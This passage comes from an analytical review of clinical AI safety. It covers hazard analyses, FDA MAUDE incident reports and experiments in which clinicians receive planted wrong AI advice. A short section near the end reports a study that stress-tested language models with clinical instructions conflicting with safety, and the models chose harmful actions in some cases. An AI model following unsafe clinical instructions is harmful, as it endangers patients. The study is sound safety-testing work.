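The boundary is wide and includes the people who maintain patient records, the suppliers of software tools, the developer, the regulator, the clinician and the patient. Ryan and colleagues could therefore trace a path from a gap in the training data to a poor prediction and then to the wrong treatment. However, once the prediction reaches the consultation, most of the remedies depend on the clinician.

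The second and third remedies both give priority to clinical expertise, although the problems are opposites. This protects the patient if the prediction is wrong, but preserves the clinician's mistake if the prediction is right. Nobody knows during the appointment which case applies. Following up patients may reveal it later, which could help improve the tool but comes too late for that decision.

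The explanations are also an uncertain safeguard. They are meant to help clinicians spot wrong predictions, but Ryan and colleagues point out that some factors can have a similar influence whether the predicted risk is high or low. For unhelpful explanations, they again propose discussion and expertise.

Ryan and colleagues recognise that the extra tasks could overload clinicians and lengthen appointments, and that the tool could increase the clinician's burden of risk, which it was meant to reduce. They worry that the clinician will become a "liability sink", a person who takes the blame for outputs that others produced. They did not rank the problems and left assessing likelihood and severity to future work, so a hospital would need another method to decide which to address first.

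### Bowtie analysis and the event in the middle

According to the Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis* (2024), an NHS guide, a bowtie diagram usually has only one central event. The event could be a patient receiving the wrong drug, for example. Analysts put the threats that could cause the event on the left and its possible consequences on the right. They then mark the barriers that should stop each threat or limit each consequence.

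In *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications*, Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues (2024) centred their hazard analysis on automation bias. They traced its causes and consequences, and proposed measures to prevent it during model design and to limit its effects once the tool is in use.

This choice presupposes that over-reliance is important. Every threat in the diagram is a cause of automation bias, and every consequence is a result of it. There is no obvious place for a model error that harms a patient even though the clinician checked carefully, or for a correct alert that a tired nurse ignores. The diagram can show in detail how over-reliance arises, but not whether it is a bigger danger than either of these.

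If the central event were instead a patient with sepsis going untreated, the threats would include a model that misses the case, a record without the latest blood test and an alert that the nurse never sees. The clinician's own assessment would be a barrier, and over-reliance would weaken it, as would fatigue and a full waiting room. Some bowtie practitioners prefer to treat human error as a weakness in a barrier rather than as a threat.

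The Health Economics Unit recommends six tests for a proposed barrier:

- Someone is responsible for it.
- The organisation's management system includes it.
- It is specific to the threat or consequence.
- It is independent of the other barriers.
- It could prevent the event if every other barrier failed.
- An auditor could confirm that it is working.

A training session on automation bias would probably fail the fifth test, because a clinician can attend it and still accept a wrong recommendation the next day. The guide classifies measures that support a barrier without being one as safeguards. A second reader who examines the scan without seeing the AI output is more likely to qualify as a barrier, as long as the hospital keeps the two readings separate.

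A bowtie diagram can include real frequencies. The Health Economics Unit describes one for sepsis, in which researchers used English hospital records to trace patients' conditions from two years before the illness to one year after it. The thickness of each line showed how many patients followed that path. Abdelwanis and colleagues instead recommend that future research measure the effect of their proposed safeguards. Those measurements would help a hospital choose between ways to reduce over-reliance, but it would need a diagram that includes both over-reliance and model error to compare the two.

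### What each analysis put first

The three FMEAs of AI or health data in the table below used the same formula, but one ranked the model as the highest risk, another a skipped check and the third unauthorised access. Because they examined different systems, their results don't contradict one another, and counting how many of these studies rank each source of risk first would be a poor way to compare the sources.

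| Study | Method | Boundary | Ranking rule | Top-ranked source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagiwara and colleagues | STPA | Interaction between clinician and diagnostic software, without data quality or algorithmic failures | Priority for causes that directly influence the interaction | Interface and clinicians' trust |
| Rismani and colleagues | STPA | Data, model development and clinical use of a sepsis model for premature babies | None | None |
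| Mercolli and colleagues | FMEA | Simplified scan process, from AI analysis to treatment | RPN | Non-robust model |
| Nair and colleagues | FMEA with suggestions from language models | Radiotherapy planning tool and its users, counting only newly identified failures | RPN agreed by experts | Skipped quality check |
| Waseem and colleagues | FMEA | Health data of several types and formats | RPN with expert review | Unauthorised access, for clinical data |
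| Festor and colleagues | AMLAS | Model's dose recommendations, without doctors' responses | None, with an equal penalty for each unsafe decision | None |
| Ryan and colleagues | Adapted HAZOP | Development and use of a diabetes predictor, including the clinician and patient | None | None |
| Abdelwanis and colleagues | Bowtie | Causes and consequences of automation bias | None, with the central event chosen in advance | Automation bias, by choice of topic |

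## What reported incidents show about device, data and use problems

Incident reports describe events in which someone believes something went wrong, so they offer a check on the rankings of hazard analysts, who have to imagine what could go wrong. In the United States, the main public collection is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, where FDA publishes reports about medical devices. Most MAUDE reports on AI devices attribute the problem to the device and few to the user, but the reporting rules make some kinds of event much more likely to appear than others.

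### Who has to report, and what

Manufacturers must tell FDA within 30 days of learning that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, requires them to investigate each event and evaluate its cause, so the explanation usually comes from the company that made the device.

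Hospitals have lighter reporting duties. According to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, they must report a suspected device-related death to both FDA and the manufacturer, but a serious injury only to the manufacturer, if they know who it is. They don't have to report malfunctions, and physicians' offices have none of these duties. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. Neither account of the Henderson case mentions an injury to the dialysis patient, so the hospital would not have had to report anything. The rules don't cover decision support that FDA doesn't regulate as a device.

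FDA receives more than two million reports a year. In FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the agency warns against using them to calculate rates, follow changes over time or compare devices. A rate of harm would need two numbers:

rate = harmful events ÷ number of uses

MAUDE includes only some of the events that occur, often without a verified cause, and does not record how many times a device was used. Ten reports about a sepsis alert could represent ten harmed patients in 1,000 alerts or in ten million.

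Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the device's first three years or so on the market. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people.

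The second period is longer, and surgeons may have used the device more often during it, which could help explain the increase. The reports also don't establish whether the AI contributed to any of the injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence that it did, but two patients who had strokes allege in lawsuits that the AI contributed to their injuries. An investigator would need the number of operations in each period and the technical records from the operations that went wrong.

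### What 266 reports described

In 2023, researchers at Macquarie University in Australia published a systematic analysis of MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices. The reports run from January 2015 to October 22, 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers searched for reports about 508 devices that earlier publications had listed as using AI, then checked approval documents and marketing material to confirm that the devices involved used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Manufacturers had filed 241 of the reports.

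Two researchers independently read each report, classified the consequences and chose one main contributing problem. They resolved disagreements by discussion, with a third researcher if necessary. They classified 248 problems (93%) as device problems, which were mainly technical, and 18 (7%) as use problems, which mainly concerned what a person did.

| Main contributing problem | Type | Events |
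|---|---|---|
| The device failed to capture data | Device | 203 |
| The device captured flawed data | Device | 15 |
| The algorithm gave a wrong or inaccurate result | Device | 25 |
| Another software function failed | Device | 3 |
| The display froze | Device | 1 |
| The user chose wrong settings or made another mistake in operating the device | Use | 11 |
| The user went against the device's instructions or intended purpose | Use | 7 |

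(These rows add up to 265, because the published categories leave one device problem unaccounted for.)

The top two rows make up the 218 events, or 82%, that the researchers attributed to data input. Most of these events were mechanical, despite the label. Parts broke or overheated, scans stopped halfway, and the arm of an X-ray machine moved without a command. Only 15 events involved flawed data, such as an image in which a known lesion was barely visible. Algorithm errors were more common than flawed data, with 25 events, including insulin doses that were too high and inaccurate heart rate measurements.

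Harm occurred in 43 events (16%). Another 175 involved a hazard that could have caused harm in other circumstances, and in 11 a user noticed the problem in time to prevent harm. *From model failure to system harm*, a later review of healthcare AI safety, repeats the statement in the study's abstract that 9% of events disrupted care. In the detailed results, 3% of events disrupted care and 9% had no consequences, so the abstract seems to have swapped the two figures.

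### Why the order changes with the measure

Harm occurred in 10 of the 18 use problems and 33 of the 248 device problems. The relative risk, which is the ratio of the two proportions, is

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (33 ÷ 248) ≈ 4.2

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 7. This allows for chance in a small sample but not for gaps in the reporting.

| Measure | Device problems | Use problems | Which ranks first |
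|---|---|---|---|
| Reported events | 248 | 18 | Device |
| Reported events with harm | 33 | 10 | Device |
| Share of reported events with harm | 13% | 56% | Use |

A regulator who wanted to prevent the largest number of reported harms would begin with device problems. The fourfold figure only compares how likely problems were to harm a patient once they had been reported to MAUDE. It resembles P2 in the ISO 14971 calculation but leaves out P1, the probability that the hazardous situation arises. A use problem could be four times as likely to hurt someone and still be the smaller risk if it happened a tenth as often.

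### Mistakes that nobody has to report

The share of reported use problems that involve harm also depends on how many harmless ones people report. According to FDA guidance quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, a manufacturer doesn't have to report an event that it decides was solely the result of user error if no device-related death or serious injury followed, though it should keep the details in its complaint files. But it must report a harmless malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

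If a nurse enters the wrong setting and a colleague corrects it before the patient is treated, the company can keep the event in its own files without reporting it. If the device had changed the setting by itself, the company might have had to report it. MAUDE will therefore tend to include use errors that hurt people but omit many that didn't.

The Macquarie figures show how much this could matter. With 57 more harmless use problems, the total would rise from 18 to 75:

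10 ÷ 75 ≈ 0.133

33 ÷ 248 ≈ 0.133

Use problems would then be no more likely to involve harm than device problems (a relative risk of 1). Only 23 unreported ones would make the difference no longer statistically significant, because the confidence interval would include 1.

This calculation assumes that every device problem reached the database, which is unlikely. If MAUDE had missed half the harmless events of both kinds, the true relative risk would be about 5.4, higher than the published figure. A difference in reporting between the two kinds could lower the ratio, but to bring it down to 1, a harmless use problem would have to be about one-eighth as likely to reach MAUDE as a harmless device problem, assuming that all the harmful events of both kinds reached it.

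An eightfold difference seems plausible because the rules exempt one kind of event from reporting and often require reports of the other, but nobody has measured it. Harm from use errors may also go unreported, since a clinician who injures a patient by misreading a screen may not think of it as a device event or may not want to report it. The fourfold figure could therefore be too high or too low, though the reporting exemption makes it more likely to be too high.

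### One mammography machine and many repeat X-rays

One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 events and 26 of the 43 harms. In 19 of these, the patient had extra X-rays, typically because a scan had stopped or the image was unusable. The others included three patients struck by moving machinery and one who felt an electric shock.

Without that machine, 17 harms remain. The researchers did not publish a breakdown of these, but their descriptions suggest that about nine came from use problems and eight from device problems. Device problems therefore led to more harms than use problems only because of this one product. The relative risk hardly changes, because excluding the machine removes most of the device problems along with most of their harms. By this estimate, harm occurred in 9 of 17 use problems and 8 of 65 device problems, so it was still a little over four times as likely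 with a use problem.

Few of the harms resemble the danger most hazard analysts of decision support had in mind, a clinician acting on wrong advice. Of the 33 harms from device problems, about 29 were extra X-rays, injuries from machinery or the electric shock. The device's result or recommendation could have been at fault in the remaining four or so. In one, a home heart monitor wrongly reported an irregular rhythm and its user had a panic attack. In another, a woman became pregnant while relying on a contraceptive app.

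The use problems are not a measure of over-reliance either. Half of the ten harms seem to come from setting up radiotherapy, for example from a patient lying a centimetre out of position. Of the two deaths in the whole sample, one followed an ultrasound scan for which the user had replaced the manufacturer's settings with their own, so the scan failed to show a leaking heart valve. Nobody knows whether the delay in treatment made a difference. (The other death appeared in an anonymous complaint about aggressive insulin dosing, which the manufacturer could not confirm.)

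In the clearest case of misplaced trust, a patient having a heart attack delayed seeking care because a home monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, as stated on its label. Six of the 18 use problems involved consumers using this kind of device, so even this small number includes problems that were not clinicians' mistakes.

### What later researchers found in the database

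Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a list of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of these reports, one that identifies microbes from laboratory samples and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor for consumers. Neither is a mammography machine, so the leading source of reports changed with the list of devices. Babic and colleagues don't conclude that these two products are especially unsafe, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

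MAUDE records each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and has no other field for severity. Malfunctions made up 91% of the reports. Many involved microbes that the laboratory system had misidentified, an error that can be trivial or life-threatening depending on the patient, and Babic and colleagues often could not tell which. The WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely, had only two reports. In both, an emergency alert failed to reach the right people. The platform would rank near the bottom by number of reports, even though a recurrence of this failure could kill someone.

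Some reports were filed under the wrong event type. Both reports filed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and neither gave any indication that the device was involved. Many of the monitor's 231 reported "malfunctions" were described as user errors, such as loading an expired cartridge of test strips. A researcher who relied on the event type would count some use problems as device problems. The Macquarie team avoided some of these errors by reading the descriptions, but they still had to rely on what the reporter knew and chose to write.

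None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. A model can perform well in one hospital and badly in another, so algorithm errors are harder to investigate without a location.

Some problems would not reach MAUDE even if everyone followed the rules. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have it. The tool is badly calibrated, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. In another of their examples, doctors find a triage tool unhelpful and stop looking at it, so they have little reason to file a report. A third tool gives its results as log odds, which most people struggle to convert into probabilities. This interface problem could cause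 frequent misdiagnoses even if the algorithm has no fault.

The standard codes for device problems do not separate AI from other software. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts reports up to August 2024 into 27 broad device problems, with a single software category for both AI and ordinary programs. It records only whether each problem was ever reported for a device, not how often. This keeps one heavily reported device from dominating the results, but it loses the frequency of each problem. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several regulators' databases. The researchers had to screen reports by hand because the device names had no AI codes and automated language processing was not accurate enough.

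The number of reports can understate the number of events, because manufacturers may put many events into one summary report. A study in The BMJ, described in HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026), examined 6,308 summary reports covering 159,503 events, for medical devices of all kinds. Some companies had entered "1" as the number of events or failed to mark the report as a summary, and these mistakes hid 11,902 events. In 57% of the reports, the manufacturer identified neither a device problem nor a use problem. If reports on AI devices have similar gaps, any breakdown into device problems and use problems covers only the cases in which someone identified the problem.

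*From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 study which found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices, or 4.8%. This is a proportion of products, so it doesn't show how often patients were harmed. Companies recall products to correct or remove them, so a clinician's misplaced trust is unlikely to lead to a recall unless someone traces it to the device's design.

Hospitals' own reporting systems could pick up events that never reach the FDA. MedStar Health lets staff use its system to report possible AI safety problems, according to *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026). Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at MedStar, called this "a weak solution" because staff may notice a problem without connecting it to the AI. Duke Health is introducing a similar option and bringing in reviewers who know about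 AI. Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke's oversight programme, said that over-reliance and poor usability often fall outside traditional reporting. A hospital that relies on staff reports may therefore find obvious software faults more often than errors caused by over-reliance.

### What a single cause leaves out

The Macquarie researchers had to assign each event to one category, and that choice can determine whether a device or its user appears to be at fault. Jabin argues in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (2026) that adding more categories won't fully solve this. In Jabin's example, an electronic prescribing system lets a doctor enter the same order twice. One hospital might record this as a user's mistake, another as a medication error and a third as a software design problem. Each label is reasonable, but none describes how the screen and the doctor's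 working conditions combined to produce the duplicate.

A radiotherapy event from MAUDE is also hard to classify. A staff member was apparently planning a treatment at home during the COVID-19 pandemic, on a laptop with a small screen, and accidentally clicked a function that moved the target area. The reviewer approved the plan without noticing, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place. The Macquarie team classified this as a user input problem. A designer could call it an interface problem, since one stray click moved the target, and a hospital manager might be more worried about the failed review.

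With only 18 use problems, a few such decisions can change the result. Suppose reviewers had blamed the design for five of the ten harmful use problems and counted them as device problems instead. Harm would then have occurred in 5 of 13 use problems and 38 of 253 device problems, and the relative risk would fall from 4.2 to 2.6. Reclassifying other events would raise it. Five people received a normal reading from the home monitor during a heart attack, and the manufacturer called these use errors because the device worked as specified. But a reading of "normal" is easy to misunderstand, so a reviewer could blame the wording. Only one of the five events was recorded as harmful, so counting all five as device problems would increase the relative risk to about 5.

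Jabin is also concerned that a classification usually records when someone noticed a problem, although the problem may have developed over months. For example, in the alarm fatigue that Rismani and colleagues predicted, an incident form might record only the missed response to a true alarm and not the months of false alarms before it.

Counting incidents also distorts the scale of problems. The 184 reports about the mammography machine may include many repetitions of a few faults. One radiotherapy report described a wrongly defined calibration curve that caused seven patients to receive too much radiation, but it counted as one harmful event. When many hospitals share an AI model, one flaw could produce hundreds of separate reports, or a single report could cover hundreds of patients.

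Jabin also objects that the label "use error" encourages organisations to hold individuals responsible for actions that a design or workload made likely. The manufacturers' reports partly support this. In several, the manufacturer concluded that the user was the cause because the device had worked as designed. But one radiotherapy manufacturer said it would consider making its software easier to use, even though the software had worked as designed.

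Jabin's article is a viewpoint with no new data, and it doesn't recommend abandoning classification. Hospitals and regulators need categories to notice that similar events keep happening. The categories are more useful when investigators also record how each event developed.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a way to do this, modelled on the meetings in which hospital doctors review cases that went badly. Investigators would reconstruct how an AI-related failure unfolded, classify it and follow up on the corrective action. They could include near misses and events in which the AI's contribution is plausible but uncertain, many of which FDA's rules don't require anyone to report. The Henderson dispute could qualify, and a review might answer some of the questions that the press accounts leave open. Such reviews still wouldn't show how often these failures happen, because reviewers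 would see only the cases brought to them.

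## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice or change the display

Researchers running an experiment control the advice clinicians receive, so they can count how often it is wrong and how often clinicians follow the wrong advice. Neither count is possible from incident reports. The researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, make some of the advice wrong on purpose and record the clinicians' decisions. They can also keep the advice the same and change only the display.

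### How planted errors separate the model from its user

In the most complete design, researchers randomly assign clinicians to judge some cases without advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. They then compare performance under each kind of advice with unaided performance to measure how much correct advice helps and how much wrong advice harms. Without the unaided cases, they can measure only the gap between correct and wrong advice, and can't tell how much of it is harm from wrong advice and how much is the missed benefit of correct advice.

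Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, defines two common measures:

over-reliance = wrong decisions after wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice

under-reliance = wrong decisions after right advice ÷ all cases with right advice

Both include mistakes that people would have made on their own. To remove those, researchers need each person's first, unaided answer. They can then calculate two narrower rates:

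switching to wrong advice = right first answers abandoned ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

rejecting right advice = wrong first answers kept ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

Suppose clinicians judge 100 cases alone and get 80 right. They then see wrong advice on all 100, abandon 24 of their right answers and stay wrong on the 20 cases they had already got wrong. Over-reliance is 44% (44 wrong decisions in 100 cases), but the switching rate is 30% (24 of the 80 right answers). Twenty of the 44 wrong decisions would have happened without the tool.

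Asking participants for their own answer before showing them advice can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who had to answer first accepted less advice, whether it was right or wrong. Johnson's participants instead judged a set of images without AI, and later judged the same images with AI, in a different order. People in the pilot studies didn't notice that the images were repeated.

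### Physicians who consulted a flawed chatbot

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

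Three reviewers, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

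These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's advice was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three unaltered cases, the whole loss came from the remaining three:

18.3 × 6 ÷ 3 ≈ 37 percentage points

According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger than the overall effect.

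However, no group worked without AI. A physician given three flawed recommendations could score lower than colleagues given six good ones and still do no worse than without AI. The trial is good evidence that flawed advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound advice, but it doesn't show whether physicians would be better off without the chatbot.

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, mentions extended shifts among the conditions that could make physicians less critical of AI advice. A 75-minute session with written cases doesn't recreate a long shift or let physicians examine a patient, so over-reliance on a ward could be higher or lower than in the trial.

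A simulated study of 223 health professionals compared AI advice with a baseline. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure is more likely a ratio of odds than of probabilities, since a probability could rise tenfold only if the professionals were right at most a tenth of the time without advice. If they were right half the time without advice, multiplying their odds by ten would raise their accuracy to about 91%.

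### A biased model and its explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is an older and much larger experiment, and the best known of this kind. It tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a systematically biased model, which errs in a consistent way instead of at random. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

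Two of the nine cases came without AI predictions and served as the baseline, McKnight's Senior Living reported. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were image-based, so a clinician could in principle have noticed that the model was relying on something irrelevant.

Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with the standard model and its explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the biased model, and the explanations did not reduce the harm. This result is a serious problem for hazard analysts who list explanations as the remedy for wrong output, as Ryan and colleagues did for their diabetes predictor.

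Experience offers some protection against wrong advice, though it may be limited. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify. The suggested category was right for the first ten, which built up the radiologists' confidence, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
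|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came from the researchers, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. Again, the study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so the fall in accuracy includes the loss of any help the right ones gave. Even so, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

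### Intensive-care doctors and dangerous doses

Doctors did much better in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) brought 38 intensive-care doctors into a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, then looked at an AI recommendation and chose again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

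The researchers wrote the advice themselves, though it resembled the output of the AI Clinician, the sepsis model from the earlier hazard analysis. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, meaning they advised extreme under- or overdosing. The companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

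| Doctors' response | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the recommendation | 83% | 29% |
| Stopped it or asked for a senior opinion | 92% | Not reported |

Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes cases in which the doctors only asked for help. The researchers assume that a senior colleague would most likely have stopped the advice from being followed. That is reasonable in a hospital with a senior doctor nearby, but less so in a small hospital at night.

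The 83% stopping rate may also be higher than it would be in everyday use. The researchers chose extreme doses partly because nobody knows exactly which moderate doses are harmful in sepsis, and they acknowledge that this could inflate the rate. They also told the doctors that the system had not yet been tested on current patients, and they set no time limit. A doctor on a busy ward has less reason to be suspicious when a certified product recommends a slightly excessive dose.

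Doctors also stopped nearly a third of the safe advice. If 10% of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would let 17 unsafe ones through and stop 261 safe ones. These errors are far from equally serious, because a doctor who stops a safe dose gives another dose, which may be just as good. The doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely even though they had the same information.

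The yes-or-no question about stopping also misses some of the advice's influence. The researchers measured how far each doctor moved towards the recommended dose:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

Influence is 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it fully. Suppose a doctor first chooses 100 millilitres an hour, sees a recommendation of 500 and settles on 200. The influence is 0.25, even if the doctor would have stopped the recommended dose from being given. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. But vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe recommendations were further from what doctors usually prescribe, so even a small influence could change the dose a lot. The doctors who were most influenced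 by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

Eye-tracking glasses gave usable recordings for nineteen of the doctors. They fixed their gaze on the AI screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. Festor and colleagues therefore question whether explanations protect well against unsafe advice, which is consistent with the result of Jabbour and colleagues.

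In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried three times to talk the doctor out of stopping the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the dispute in Henderson, but there the pressure came from a senior colleague. A nurse may find it harder to refuse a charge nurse than a doctor does to refuse a nurse, so the 5% who gave in here are a poor estimate of how often pressure from a senior colleague works.

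### Changing what the screen shows

Information about a tool's accuracy might help even if explanations don't reliably do so. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by Ning Wang, Nikolos Gurney and three colleagues, describes an experiment in which 272 people saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

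The difference makes sense, because a model that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time for patients with failing kidneys, and a nurse with such a patient needs the second figure. The participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better, so a questionnaire might have missed the improvement. However, the abstract does not identify the 272 participants as clinicians, and a display that helps the general public could be less useful to a specialist who already knows which patients are unusual.

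The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating averaged those of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

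The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, because the same physicians saw both. The result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the traffic light accounted for most of the effect, but nobody has tested this in physicians. The errors may also have been easier to detect than those in a hospital would be, because the researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's text, and other language models may detect such errors more easily than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself. Models trained on similar text could make the same mistake, and the light would then be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

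An interface can also change clinicians' trust without a detectable change in their decisions. In *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024) showed 47 critical-care physicians in Israel a simulated tool that predicts bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). Each physician used one of three screens for three patients. The first screen listed the ten values that most influenced the algorithm's predictions, though clinicians don't usually consult those values. The second showed the measurements clinicians do use, with normal ranges, and the third required the physicians to type those measurements in.

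Agreement with the predictions did not differ between the screens. Physicians who saw the algorithm's own values reported less trust, though the difference was only borderline significant (P = 0.05). Their screen also left out the familiar table of measurements, so the missing table, rather than the algorithm's values, may have lowered their trust. With about 16 physicians per screen and three cases per physician, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in agreement.

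The lower trust is hard to interpret because all the predictions were accurate. Doubt was unwarranted in this experiment, but it could protect patients if the tool made mistakes. Katzburg and colleagues wanted a screen that increases trust, but they didn't test whether it would also make physicians more likely to accept a wrong prediction.

Some designers prefer to organise the patient's information without giving a recommendation, hoping that clinicians will think for themselves. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this in an online experiment. Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems had limited time to make decisions about 12 simulated injured children who might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI for some patients, with a summary of the important information for others, and with the summary and a recommendation for the rest. Some of the recommendations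 were wrong.

The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than without AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no AI. The two AI versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that adding the recommendation improved accuracy. Neither version slowed decisions. Some clinicians used the recommendations to check their own decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

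These results don't contradict FDA's view that automation bias gets worse in emergencies, because every clinician worked under time pressure, with no slower group for comparison. More time also doesn't fully prevent over-reliance on AI. Johnson asked 52 online volunteers, who were not clinicians, to diagnose a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures. Those who thought that the disease was life-threatening and that more money depended on their accuracy took longer with AI support but over-relied on wrong advice more than the others. On the narrower measure, they typically abandoned about 67% of their correct first answers after wrong advice, compared with 58% in the low-stakes group, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

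### Testing language models without a clinician

A model can also follow a bad instruction, and researchers can test this without clinicians. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, describes a study led by Mount Sinai that the journal Communications Medicine published on September 26. The researchers gave 20 open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, prepared clinical instructions that conflicted with safety. The models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. A brief reminder to verify the request or pass it to someone else cut the harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a relative reduction of 39%. The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models.

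The experiment had 601 cases and more than ten million outputs, but 501 of the cases were variants of 50 templates. The other 100 came from a hospital database. The number of outputs makes the average precise for these cases without making them more typical of a hospital. In about a fifth of the sets of ten identical runs, the models' answers fell into more than one category, so a hospital that tries a dangerous request once and gets a safe answer can't assume the next answer will be safe.

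The 10.1% can't be multiplied by the 17% of unsafe recommendations that doctors failed to stop in the intensive-care simulation to estimate the share of recommendations that endanger a patient. The Mount Sinai cases were designed to include a conflict with safety, and most requests to a clinical chatbot presumably don't include one. The researchers state that their work does not estimate clinical risk in deployed systems.

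The reminder is also hard to classify as a model or interface improvement, because it changed neither the models' parameters nor anything a clinician sees.

### Do vignettes measure the right behaviour?

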